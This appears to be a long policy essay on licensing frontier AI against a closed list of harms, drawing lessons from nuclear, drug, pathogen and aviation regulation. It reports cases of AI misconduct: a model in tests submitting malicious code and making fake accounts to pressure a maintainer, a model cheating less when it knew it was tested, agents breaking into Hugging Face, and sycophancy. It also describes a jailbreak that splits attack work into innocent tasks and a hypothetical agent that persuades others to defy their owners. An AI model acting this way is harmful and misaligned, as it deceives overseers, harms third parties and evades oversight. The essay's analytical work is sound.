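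Both kinds of tester can have accidents. AISI (2026) reported that during its own hacking tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. The attempt caused no real harm. The four incidents that Anthropic disclosed all happened in tests built by one outside partner. A configuration error had left those tests connected to the internet. A licensing law would therefore need safety rules for testers too.

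### If the examiners run out of time

Setting a deadline for the regulator raises the question of what happens if the regulator misses it. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal, which the Institute for Security and Technology reproduces and criticises, would require CAISI to test the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If it missed the deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

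This protects developers from an office that never answers, but the institute warns that it makes the requirement weakest when CAISI is busiest. A company could also benefit from applying at the same time as its competitors, or from submitting a model that takes a long time to test. Drug regulators had a similar problem. *Certified Safe* notes that the 1938 law gave them only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug, and that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, when it also required clinical trials.

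A law could instead treat a missed deadline as a refusal, but then an understaffed office could stop a safe model by doing nothing. The institute prefers a limited extension. An extension seems the better default for biological weapons, where the most informative trials take months, and especially for open weights, which nobody can recall once they are released.

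## Why AI harms are hard to list in advance

The evidence in a licence application covers only the harms that somebody thought to put on the list. The main objection to a closed list is that nobody can write a complete one for a general-purpose model, for five reasons:

- The model has no fixed set of uses.
- The same output can help one person and harm another.
- New abilities appear after lawmakers have finished the list.
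- Developers and models adapt to whatever the regulator tests.
- Some harms build up across many systems, with no single event to test for.

If this argument is right, a regulator with a closed list of harms will eventually have to license a model that does serious harm. Each reason for the argument has a good reply, and some of the replies weaken it considerably.

### Uses that nobody planned

An AI developer's customers decide what to use a model for and what to connect it to, whereas a drug company applies to sell a medicine for a particular disease at a particular dose. If a model has ten optional tools, customers can switch them on in 1,024 (2^10) combinations, and some dangers arise only when tools are combined. For example, a malicious web page may trick a model into buying something, but only if the model can both browse the web and use a payment card.

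However, regulators can approve a car for sale without listing its uses, because they test features such as brakes that matter on every trip. They could similarly test a model for dangerous abilities, which are fewer than its uses. The same ability to write malware could help one user rob a bank and another shut down a hospital, so a list of abilities can be short even if the possible uses are too many to list.

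This reply works for harms that require a rare ability. It works less well when the ability is ordinary and the harm comes from how people rely on it. For example, a chatbot can keep a lonely teenager talking until three in the morning just by answering agreeably, which most customers also want.

### The same output in different hands

An AI model may write the same report on the weak points in a hospital's network for the hospital's security team and for a gang planning to extort the hospital, and both would find it useful. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The attackers divided the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that they were testing defences.

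A small change in the prompt can also change a test's result. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes a test of whether an early version of GPT-4 would reveal email addresses from earlier in its input. It revealed none when examiners asked for them directly. When the prompt included one example of a model revealing such data, it did so in 51% of trials, and with three examples it did so in 84%. A regulator that only asked directly would have found no leaks. The three authors work for an auditing firm, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the results support their view that naming a risk is easier than turning it into a test.

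A regulator can deal with much of this by testing what the model would do for a determined expert with bad intentions. That makes sense for nerve agents, because hardly anyone has a good reason to ask for a recipe. For hacking, the same test could keep useful tools from people who defend hospitals against cyberattacks. So the regulator has to decide how hostile a user to assume for each harm on the list, and that decision may affect who gets a licence as much as the list does.

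### Abilities that arrive after the list

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two results from July that few lawmakers would have thought to test for in 2024. The company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

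The wording of laws can go out of date too. Less than a year after the EU's AI Act came into force, Caputo (2025) noticed in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the Act regulates general-purpose "models", while more of the risk was coming from the "systems" and "agents" that companies build with them.

But a new ability often fits an existing category. Breaking a cipher is a cyber risk whether a person or a model does it, so the cyber heading in S. 5616, the Senate bill of December 2024, would arguably have covered Anthropic's results without amendment. Broad headings go out of date more slowly than narrow ones, but they also give applicants less guidance. A developer that had to control "cyber risks" in 2025 would have prepared for malware and stolen passwords, and might not have thought of testing whether its model could do new mathematics.

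### Adapting to the test

If a licence covers five harms, a developer will probably move safety staff to those five from everything else. Economists know the same problem from performance pay. If a school rewards teachers only for their pupils' test scores, teachers spend less time on whatever the tests leave out.

Models can also adapt to tests. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less often when its instructions mentioned a test. Training can have a similar effect even if the model doesn't know it is being tested, if the developer keeps adjusting the model until it refuses the examiners' questions but not other versions of them.

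Adapting to a test is good if the only way to pass is to be safe. Carmakers design for crash tests, and their passengers are more likely to survive real crashes. An AI regulator could make its tests harder to pass without being safe by keeping its questions secret and changing them often. This would improve the tests for the five listed harms, but it would not bring back the staff who used to work on other harms.

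### Harms with no single event

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30% of qualified applicants. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. If they all use the same AI model and it gives each of them the same answer, the chance is 30%. But an examiner who tested any one employer's system would find the same 30% error rate in both cases.

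Environmental regulators face a similar problem, because a river can become toxic even if no single factory releases enough waste to poison it. They can cap the total waste released into the river and give each factory a permit for part of it. An AI regulator could likewise limit how many employers rely on one screening model. But a pollution permit needs a unit, such as a tonne of waste, and nobody has one for a model's contribution to unemployment or loneliness. Until somebody finds one, other laws are probably a better way to deal with these harms than testing each model.

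### What 1,700 risks do and do not show

Researchers at MIT keep a database of AI risks taken from other people's published lists and classifications. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* reports that it contains more than 1,700 risks from 74 sources. The first version, from August 2024, had about 770 risks from 43 sources, according to MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

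Much of this growth came from the researchers reading more rather than from new dangers, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the list of harms will never be finished. Five of the nine sources they added in December 2025 were from 2023 or 2024. The same risk can also appear many times under different names. For example, Galdon Clavell and colleagues matched the leaking of personal data to entries in seven other frameworks.

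The entries also vary in importance. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), who built the database, explain in *The AI Risk Repository* that the database does not record how likely or severe each risk is. It also mixes causes with results, so a badly trained model and the harm it does can be separate entries. A regulator would therefore not need a separate test for each of the 1,700 entries.

The number of categories is a better guide. Slattery and colleagues sort the risks into 24 "subdomains", such as fraud or environmental harm, up from 23 in the first version. The number of entries more than doubled but required only one new subdomain, which suggests that the main types of harm are limited in number. However, the new subdomain, for risks from several AI systems interacting, describes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face better than most of the others. Lawmakers who had copied the 2024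 categories into a closed list would have left this subdomain out.

No source in the database covers all 24 subdomains. The average source mentions eight, the broadest mentions 19, and only 5% discuss risks from interacting systems. This is partly because the sources have different purposes. A paper about privacy, for example, has no need to discuss jobs. The sources also divide the subject differently. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes some classifications that sort risks by the kind of harm and another that sorts them by who caused the harm, when, and whether they meant to. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) states that there is no agreed list of harms and offers one with more than 66 types.

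The small overlap between the groups is a good reason not to have a single committee write the list. It is weaker evidence that harms can't be foreseen, because the groups together covered far more harms than any one group did.

AI users notice details that experts miss. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for complaints and worries about AI. The model flagged about 575,000 posts, which the researchers sorted into 12 categories and 47 narrower types. These covered the established risks and added details that expert lists overlook, including several distinct kinds of privacy violation. The count is only approximate, since about 30% of the flagged posts in a sample were not about AI harm. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and more often American than the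 general public.

One growing complaint was grief after a company discontinued an AI companion. This harm would be awkward to put on a licensing list, because a regulator could cause it by withdrawing a licence.

### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have long argued about how much a law should settle in advance. They call a speed limit of 55 miles an hour a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard, distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or an official decides afterwards what a standard required.

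Rules take more work to write than standards, because somebody has to work out the right speed for each road. But standards are harder to apply, since every driver has to guess what a judge would think and every judge has to consider the question anew. A rule is therefore better when the same situation comes up often, and a standard when situations are rare or differ widely.

Frontier licensing would involve few applications. Suppose researching and writing a precise rule for one harm costs $10 million, and the rule saves $100,000 per application compared with judging each case individually. The rule pays for itself after 100 applications. If five developers each apply four times a year, that takes five years, by which time the rule may be written for outdated technology. But if every new version and every internal use needed a licence, there could be hundreds of applications a year, and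 precise rules would pay for themselves much sooner.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend in *From Principles to Rules* that governments start with broad principles for frontier AI, supervise closely how developers apply them, and write more specific rules as they learn. They assume that the risks are changing fast, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed instructions, and that developers can cope with some uncertainty. They say more rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

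A closed list usually combines strict rules with looser standards. S. 5616 had a strict rule about which harms counted, since officials could consider only five. But "cyber risks" worked as a standard, because officials would have decided later what it meant. The argument that AI harms are hard to list in advance applies to the strict rule. Lawmakers could loosen that rule, for example by letting officials consider other serious risks, and still write precise tests for the harms that experts understand.

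### What a contract leaves out

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. All real contracts are incomplete because nobody can write down what each side should do in every situation. Some situations are unforeseeable, and others are too unlikely to be worth the lawyers' time. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, applied this idea to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018).

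"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" describes a robot whose designer rewards it for carrying boxes across a room. Later, somebody puts a vase in the way. The reward doesn't mention vases, so the robot knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk around it. The worker knows what the employer would want, and also that a court or an angry boss might treat "don't break things" as part of the job. The robot has only its reward, without the law and custom that fill the gaps in the worker's contract.

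Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were writing about how to design AI systems, but their idea also applies well to licensing. A closed list is like a contract in which the government promises a licence to any developer that controls the listed harms. If a model turns out to be dangerous in some other way, the law requires the regulator to ignore that danger, just as the robot ignores the vase.

The comparison also shows that incompleteness is not a good enough reason to abandon a list. Businesses routinely sign incomplete contracts, and these work tolerably well because someone has the authority to settle what the contract doesn't cover. Under a closed list, no one has the authority to decide how to treat harms the list omits.

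### The list of December 2024, two years later

S. 5616 has a closed list of five CBRN and cyber risks. The table applies those five risks to eight developments from the two years after the senators introduced the bill, to show how the list would have worked in practice.

The comparison favors the bill because it assumes that Congress passed the bill at once, that every model was above the computing threshold, and that officials were ready to test in January 2025. But the U.S. Senate text gave the new office up to 180 days to open and a year to design its evaluation, so the office might not have tested a model before December 2025.

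| Development | On the list? | Did the developer need to notify the office? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons (May 2025) | Yes | Yes | Listed and caught |
| OpenAI's Astra reaches a "critical" level of hacking ability (September 2026) | Yes | Yes | Listed and caught |
| Hackers use Claude against about 30 organisations (disclosed November 2025) | Yes | Yes | Ambiguous, because the evaluation might have missed it |
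| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (July 2026) | Yes | No, because OpenAI had not released them | Listed but outside the gate |
| AI models find weaknesses in cryptography (announced December 2026) | Probably | No, because the companies had not released the models | Listed but outside the gate |
| Chatbots give wrong answers about voting (October 2026) | No | Only about other risks | Unlisted |
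| Chatbots may worsen users' mental health (2025 and 2026) | No | Only about other risks | Unlisted |
| Employers hire fewer white-collar workers, possibly because of AI (reported November 2026) | No | Only about other risks | Unlisted |

The companies' own policies caught the two risks that the list would have caught. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. OpenAI at first limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). These cases show that the risks were testable, but not that a licence would have handled them better. Under the bill, though, OpenAI would have had to notify the office before giving access to testers from outside the company, because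 the bill treated any access "outside the custody of the developer" as deployment.

The hacking campaign with Claude is harder to classify. Outsiders used a released model to carry out a cyberattack, which is what the senators had in mind, and the harm was on the list. But each of the attackers' requests could look harmless, and the model might have refused if an evaluation had openly asked it for help with an attack. Whether the evaluation detected the danger would have depended on how well officials had designed it.

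The list was adequate for the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill required the evaluation and notice only before release. It also directed developers to follow official standards for reducing cyber risks during training and for protecting their models' weights. Those standards might have made OpenAI more careful, but OpenAI would not have had to submit the agents for review before running its test. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI had admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

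The cryptographic weaknesses are a harder case, because it is not clear what a licence could have done about them. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government and are keeping their methods secret. They say there is no immediate threat to the public. Replacing their own cryptography had been several years away, and they have moved it up to the first half of 2027.

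Three days earlier, US security agencies had publicly warned of discoveries by AI companies that affect some systems in use, and the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to switch to quantum-resistant encryption faster (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). NIST (2026), which sets US cryptographic standards, said it had assessed research results reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its newer, post-quantum standards.

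Officials could probably have treated a model that finds such flaws as a cyber risk. But the companies found the flaws before release, so there was no deployment to prohibit. Refusing a licence later might stop customers from using the same model to find the flaws again, but it would not repair the cryptography or prevent another laboratory from finding them. The companies argue that they test for these abilities partly to give defenders time to act. If so, a law that discouraged this testing would have made things worse.

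The three unlisted harms are quite different. Wrong answers about voting are easy to measure, since an examiner can compare them with official information. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots in which 14% of the answers given in October about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. A regulator could run such a test in a few days, but under S. 5616 it could not have required one.

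Harm to mental health is harder to measure. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused their distress, because people already in crisis may turn to a chatbot for help. Families have sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to relatives' suicides. There is clearer evidence that OpenAI overlooked a relevant test. In April 2025 it withdrew an update within days because the update made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company later admitted that its checks before release had not included a specific test for this.

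The possible job losses are the largest harm and the least suited to licensing. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. The report it described attributes the gap to people employers never hired, and names AI only as a possible cause. Even if AI caused the whole gap, no examiner could have found the effect by testing one model.

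The senators could have predicted all three of these harms in December 2024. Economists had been debating AI and jobs for years, and the first version of the MIT database already had categories for false information, unhealthy reliance on AI and declining employment. Lawmakers left these harms off because they wanted a short list of threats to national security. The comparison therefore suggests that a closed list will miss serious harms, even foreseeable ones. The obstacles were choosing what the list was for, finding tests and deciding which harms a licence could prevent, so a more imaginative committee would not have solved the problem.

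### Can a short list be enough?

One defence of a short list is that the worst harms may come through a few known routes. An attacker who wants to kill thousands of people would most likely use a pathogen, a poison, a nuclear or radiological device or an attack on vital computer systems. A regulator can guard these routes without predicting who will attack or why. There is some support for this in the two years after S. 5616, when the incidents that most alarmed governments involved hacking or cryptography. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an open letter in which more than 100 companies warned that hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

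But the routes are not fixed, and S. 5616 left out the case of a model escaping its developer's control. The defence also applies only to sudden disasters. It is a good reason to list weapons and cyberattacks first, but not to forbid the regulator from considering other harms.

Lawmakers could instead list outcomes without their causes. A law might refuse a licence to any model likely to kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, by whatever means. Such a law would cover the synchronised bond selling in the earlier example, even though no one had thought of it when the law passed.

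If the law lists outcomes, such as 50 deaths, instead of causes, the applicant has to work out what the causes might be. A developer can test whether its model helps people grow a virus, but not whether the model will cause 50 deaths by some means nobody has thought of. The developer therefore has to make its own list of possible causes, which will also have gaps. A list of outcomes works better for reporting incidents or awarding damages, when the harm has already happened and investigators can look for the cause. In a licence, it would at least let an official act on a danger discovered during the review.

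The best reply to this argument is that an incomplete list may still be better than none. Suppose 60% of the harm expected from a model is of listed kinds, and licensing prevents half of it. Total harm then falls by 30%. The unlisted harm, which makes up the other 40%, would have to grow by three-quarters to cancel out that benefit. Moving a few safety researchers to the listed harms would probably not increase it that much.

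If a licensing law shielded licensed developers from lawsuits or stopped states from passing their own AI laws, a narrow list of harms would weaken protection against every harm it left out. S. 5616 did neither, so a family who blamed a chatbot for a death could still have sued.

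## Ways to cover harms that are not on the list

Regulators of nuclear reactors, drugs, pathogens and aircraft have all worked from lists and encountered dangers that were not on them. They adopted remedies that let officials act on unlisted dangers, but each remedy has raised costs, caused delays or made regulation less predictable.

To see how these remedies would work for AI, suppose a company applies to sell a system of agents that negotiate sales for businesses. The regulator has a closed list of five CBRN and cyber risks, as in S. 5616, and the system passes every test. But in the logs of a practice session, an examiner notices that other companies' purchasing agents often paid more than the maximum price their owners had set. They did so in 60 of 100 negotiations, compared with four of 100 for the company's previous system. The new system's agents did not break into anything or make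 a false statement, and nobody can explain why the purchasing agents exceeded their limits.

Many customers would pay for a system that can persuade other agents to ignore their instructions. But the same system might get a hospital's agents to give up scarce medicines, or a bank's agents to release money. Because the closed list doesn't include these harms, the regulator has to grant the licence.

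### Reactors and the accidents on the list

For decades American regulators licensed reactors mainly against a list of "design-basis" accidents. The applicant had to show by calculation that the plant could survive each one without releasing a dangerous amount of radiation. The best-known was a sudden break in the largest pipe that carries cooling water. Engineers tended to assume that a plant able to cope with this break could cope with smaller ones.

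On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape slowly. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed. The operators thought the system had too much water, so they turned down the emergency pumps, and about half the reactor's core melted. A commission appointed by President Carter criticised regulators for concentrating on large breaks when small ones were more likely. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier. The operators there had noticed in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

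A 1975 government study led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, had already used another method. It started with individual faults and traced what might follow from each. Suppose a valve sticks open once in 50 years of operation, operators misread the fault one time in 20, and they fail to correct the mistake one time in 10. Multiplied together, these rates give one damaged core in 10,000 years from that sequence. An analyst can add up many such sequences to estimate a plant's total risk and see which faults contribute most to it. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break.

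Reviewers had criticised the study for greatly understating its uncertainty, but after the accident regulators took the method more seriously. In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked every American plant to search systematically for its weak points, and nearly all used this method. Applicants with new reactor designs must now submit such an analysis. The NRC also kept its list of design-basis accidents.

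The method covers only the sequences that an analyst thinks of, and multiplying probabilities is misleading if several failures share a cause. If two backup generators each fail one time in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail together one time in 10,000. But if one flood would disable both, the chance of losing both is at least as high as the chance of that flood. In March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The water disabled nearly all the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had included a tsunami on its list but had prepared for one of only about six metres. Its engineers had calculated in 2008 that waves of more than 15 metres were possible, and the company had asked for more research instead of building defences.

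The NRC then added a requirement that does not depend on the cause of an accident. Since 2012 it has required plants to be ready to cool their reactors, with the help of portable pumps and generators, after losing both normal and backup power.

An AI developer would struggle to copy the probability calculations. Nuclear engineers have records of how often valves and pumps fail, but nobody has similar records for AI agents, and developers replace their models every few months. The company in the example could lay out a sequence of events in which its system persuades a hospital's agent to give up medicines and the staff fail to notice, but it would have to guess most of the probabilities.

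The requirement for portable pumps is easier to adapt. A regulator could require every agent system to have complete logs, a limit on the number of copies running at once, and a way for a person to stop them all within minutes. The company could prepare before applying, and the precautions might contain a harm that nobody had predicted. But the regulator would still not know whether the system was safe enough to license, and being able to stop the copies helps only if somebody notices the harm in time.

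### Thresholds of deaths and money

Estimating a risk is useful to a regulator only if somebody has decided how much risk is acceptable. In 1986 the NRC set a goal that nuclear accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already face. The goal does not specify causes, such as a failed pipe or valve, so it applies to any accident, listed or not.

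An AI law could likewise take the thresholds in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, drop the list of causes and add a probability. It might refuse a licence if a model has more than a one in 10,000 chance per year of killing over 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage.

Removing the listed causes would still leave gaps. The U.S. House of Representatives text counts damage to property, but its definition of property excludes "the loss of value of equity". Shareholders could therefore lose far more than $1 billion in a market crash that AI caused, and none of that loss would count. The text also covers only "foreseeable" risks, and an official might struggle to argue that a harm was foreseeable if the AI ability behind it had only recently been discovered.

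The regulator would judge the negotiating agents on the company's estimate of the damage they might do. Some of that damage is simple to calculate. If the system handles $20 billion of sales a year and raises prices by 6%, buyers lose $1.2 billion. But lawyers could dispute whether overpaying counts as damage, and the loss would come from thousands of separate deals. Two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of 1,000 when estimating deaths. The company would know the threshold in advance, but not whether the regulator would place the system above it.

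### Drugs designed to escape the list

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 lists drugs by name. A chemist can get around such a list by changing a molecule slightly. Around 1979, dealers in California began selling alpha-methylfentanyl, a variant of the painkiller fentanyl, as heroin, and users died of overdoses. Officials banned it in 1981, and underground laboratories moved on to other variants.

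Congress responded in 1986 with a catch-all law, the Federal Analogue Act. It treats a substance meant for human consumption as a banned drug if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in the two most restricted classes. Most courts also require that the substance have a similar or stronger effect, or that the seller presented it as having one.

Chemists have no agreed measure of "substantially similar". In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado heard experts disagree about a drug called AET and dismissed the charges because the law had not given the defendants fair warning. Most courts have upheld the Act since then. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a case about stimulants sold as "bath salts", the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew either that the substance was illegal under drug law or which features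 made it an analogue. This requirement protects people who had no way of knowing, but it makes prosecutions harder. The jury in the next case may also hear the same argument about chemistry.

Congress eventually returned to something closer to a list for fentanyl and its relatives, the deadliest family of drugs. A 2025 law permanently bans fentanyl-related substances, which it defines by the parts of the fentanyl molecule a chemist might change. Dealers and police can check a substance against this description, but it also covers variants that may turn out to be harmless or medically useful.

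Vagueness is less of a problem in licensing than in criminal law, where a drug dealer can go to prison for guessing wrongly about whether a molecule is banned. A developer can ask the regulator before it releases a model. Under American export controls, the government can also tell a company that it needs a licence for certain unlisted goods. In August 2022 it told the chip-maker Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 AI chips to China. Officials did not publish general rules for such chips until October. Nvidia had no warning before the letter, but afterwards it knew which products needed a licence.

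A catch-all clause would let officials refuse to license the negotiating agents if the unfamiliar ability was similar enough to a listed harm. The regulator's experts might compare it to a cyberattack, because in both cases an outsider makes a system act against its owner's wishes. The company's experts would reply that nobody gained unauthorised access to a computer, and that salespeople persuade buyers to exceed their budgets every day. The regulator would decide, and a court might review the decision. Even if the company had expected this dispute, it could not have predicted the outcome.

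After this case, lawmakers could write a narrower clause about inducing other people's AI systems to ignore their instructions. That clause would be clearer to later applicants, but nobody could have written it before seeing the ability.

### Pathogens described instead of named

A 2012 US policy on federally funded biology used two lists, one of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a disease spread more easily. A project needed special review only if it matched an entry on both. The first list included the Ebola virus and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, but no coronavirus. So when Covid-19 appeared, the policy did not cover experiments on the virus that causes it. A separate 2017 policy described potential pandemic pathogens in general terms, but it covered only research that the health department was considering funding.

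In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy to replace both. One part still relied mainly on a list of agents, though a longer one. The other covered any work that scientists could reasonably expect to create a pathogen able to spread widely among people and cause serious disease, whether or not the pathogen was on the list. Scientists would first judge their own projects. If they thought a project might qualify, their institution and the funding agency would review it.

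The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes pathogens more harmful or more contagious. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, and they missed the deadline. Meanwhile, the National Institutes of Health asked the scientists and institutions it funds to identify which of their projects fell under the order's broad definition. A general description can cover undiscovered organisms. But two laboratories doing similar work may read it differently, and a cautious one may stop harmless research.

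If AI law described harms in this way, the company selling the negotiating agents would be the first to judge whether serious harm was reasonably likely. It knows the system best, but it has the strongest reason to answer no. In the example, the company had not noticed the ability, and an outside examiner found it in the logs. A law that relies on descriptions would therefore still need someone independent to look for abilities that fit them.

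### Special conditions for new aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks each new type of aircraft against published standards. If a design has a "novel or unusual" feature that the standards do not adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions for that design, which must provide the same level of safety as the existing standards. The FAA normally publishes a draft for comment, and the manufacturer must meet the final version. This lets the agency address a new danger in one design without first rewriting the rules for everyone else.

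In 2007 the FAA wrote special conditions for the large lithium-ion batteries in the Boeing 787, because its existing standards were written for older kinds of battery. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million hours of flight. In January 2013, when the whole fleet had flown for less than 100,000 hours, two batteries failed within ten days. One of them caught fire in a parked aircraft in Boston. The FAA grounded the 787 for about three months. It had correctly identified the new feature and written rules for it, but the tests had not shown how overheating in one cell could spread to the others.

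Special conditions also depend on the regulator learning that a feature is new. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. A congressional investigation found that in 2013 Boeing employees discussed presenting MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new could mean more certification work and pilot training. MCAS contributed to crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019 that killed a total of 346 people.

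*Certified Safe* bases its plan mainly on the FAA's process, which it calls remarkably successful, citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with more than 10 million flights a year. This record is impressive, but it leaves out the two MAX crashes, which happened abroad in aircraft the FAA had certified.

To get permission to train a model under the same plan, an AI developer would have to estimate how the model's abilities would develop. If the model turned out to have an ability missing from the estimate, the regulator would have a natural reason to set special conditions. For example, it might allow the negotiating agents to get other agents to break their owners' instructions in no more than four of every 100 negotiations, the rate for the previous system. The company could comment on this limit, run the test and adjust the system until it passed.

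This remedy probably suits the example best, because the examiner can measure the ability even though nobody understands it. The company could not have predicted the condition before applying, but before the final decision it would know what it had to prove. It would also have to wait while officials designed the test, and the first version could miss the danger, as happened with the 787's batteries.

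### A general duty to show safety

A law could also leave out the list and require developers to show that their models are safe. British employers have had a similar duty since 1974, when Parliament required them to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer who is prosecuted has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that US senators were considering something like this in September 2026. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, described the work as dealing with catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If officials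 interpreted "catastrophic" that way, the general duty would cover little more than a short list does.

A company with a general duty cannot defend itself just by showing that it passed every test. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can lead to a "box-ticking attitude". A general duty instead gives companies a reason to look for strange abilities before an examiner finds them. But if a company worries that its records will count against it, it may choose to look less closely.

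The company selling the negotiating agents would have to explain, probably in a safety case, what the ability could do and how the company had limited the danger. The regulator would decide whether this was enough. The company could have predicted that it would have to deal with the ability, but not how much research or how many safeguards the regulator would expect. British employers, by contrast, can consult decades of guidance and court decisions.

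### Weighing benefits against risks

Regulators approve many medicines they know are dangerous, because the benefits to patients outweigh the harms. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve thalidomide, which turned out to cause severe birth defects. In 1998 the FDA approved the same drug for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep pregnant women from taking it. The drug was as dangerous as before, but it now had an important use and there was a way to limit the harm.

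The July text of the FRONTIER Act would apply a similar test to AI, considering how likely and how large the benefits and catastrophic risks are. But it counts only the listed kinds of catastrophe as risks, so it would not cover an unlisted harm. A regulator could use the same test without that limit.

Such a test can depend on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a model brings benefits of $20 billion a year and has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. But if the chance is one in 400, which no existing evaluation could distinguish from one in 1,000, the expected loss is $25 billion a year and the model fails.

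Medicines are easier to judge than general-purpose models, partly because a trial can measure benefits and side effects in the same patients, who all have the disease the drug is for. The patient who accepts the risk also gets the benefit. With a general-purpose model, the developer and its customers get much of the benefit, while the victims of a disaster may never have used it.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell studied these differences in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They defined approval regulation as a system in which the government requires experiments on a product and decides whether to license it based at least partly on the results. They expected that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI, because the product is hard to define, many companies may share responsibility for it, and the harm can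 spread from one place to another. Some harms are also so unfamiliar that nobody can give them a probability. They did not reject the idea, however, and thought that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could solve some of these problems.

For the negotiating agents, the company might claim the $1.2 billion in higher prices as a benefit. The regulator should not accept this, because buyers lose what sellers gain. The real benefits would include the staff time the agents save, which the company could estimate before applying. But the company could not predict what figure officials would put on the danger, and that figure could easily decide the case.

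### Release in stages

Drug companies usually test a new medicine on a few dozen people, then hundreds of patients, and then several hundred or several thousand more, so an unexpected side effect in an early stage hurts only a few people. The last stage can still miss a rare side effect. If one occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has only a 26% chance of including even one case. Some dangers become clear only after approval. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after it went on sale, when a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

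AI developers have used staged release too. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, so it could watch for misuse.

A regulator could let the company supply its negotiating agents to 20 businesses for three months, for deals that don't involve hospitals, banks or power companies. The company would have to report every case it found of another agent breaking its owner's instructions. Officials would then decide on the next stage using evidence from real deals, which they don't have when the company applies. If the law set out the stages in advance, the company could plan for them, although it could not be sure of reaching the last one.

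But releasing a system to 20 businesses cannot show what would happen if half the economy used it, so some harms would appear only in the last stage. Staged release also cannot work once a developer has published a model's weights. And it starts too late for harms that occur during development, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Liability as a backstop

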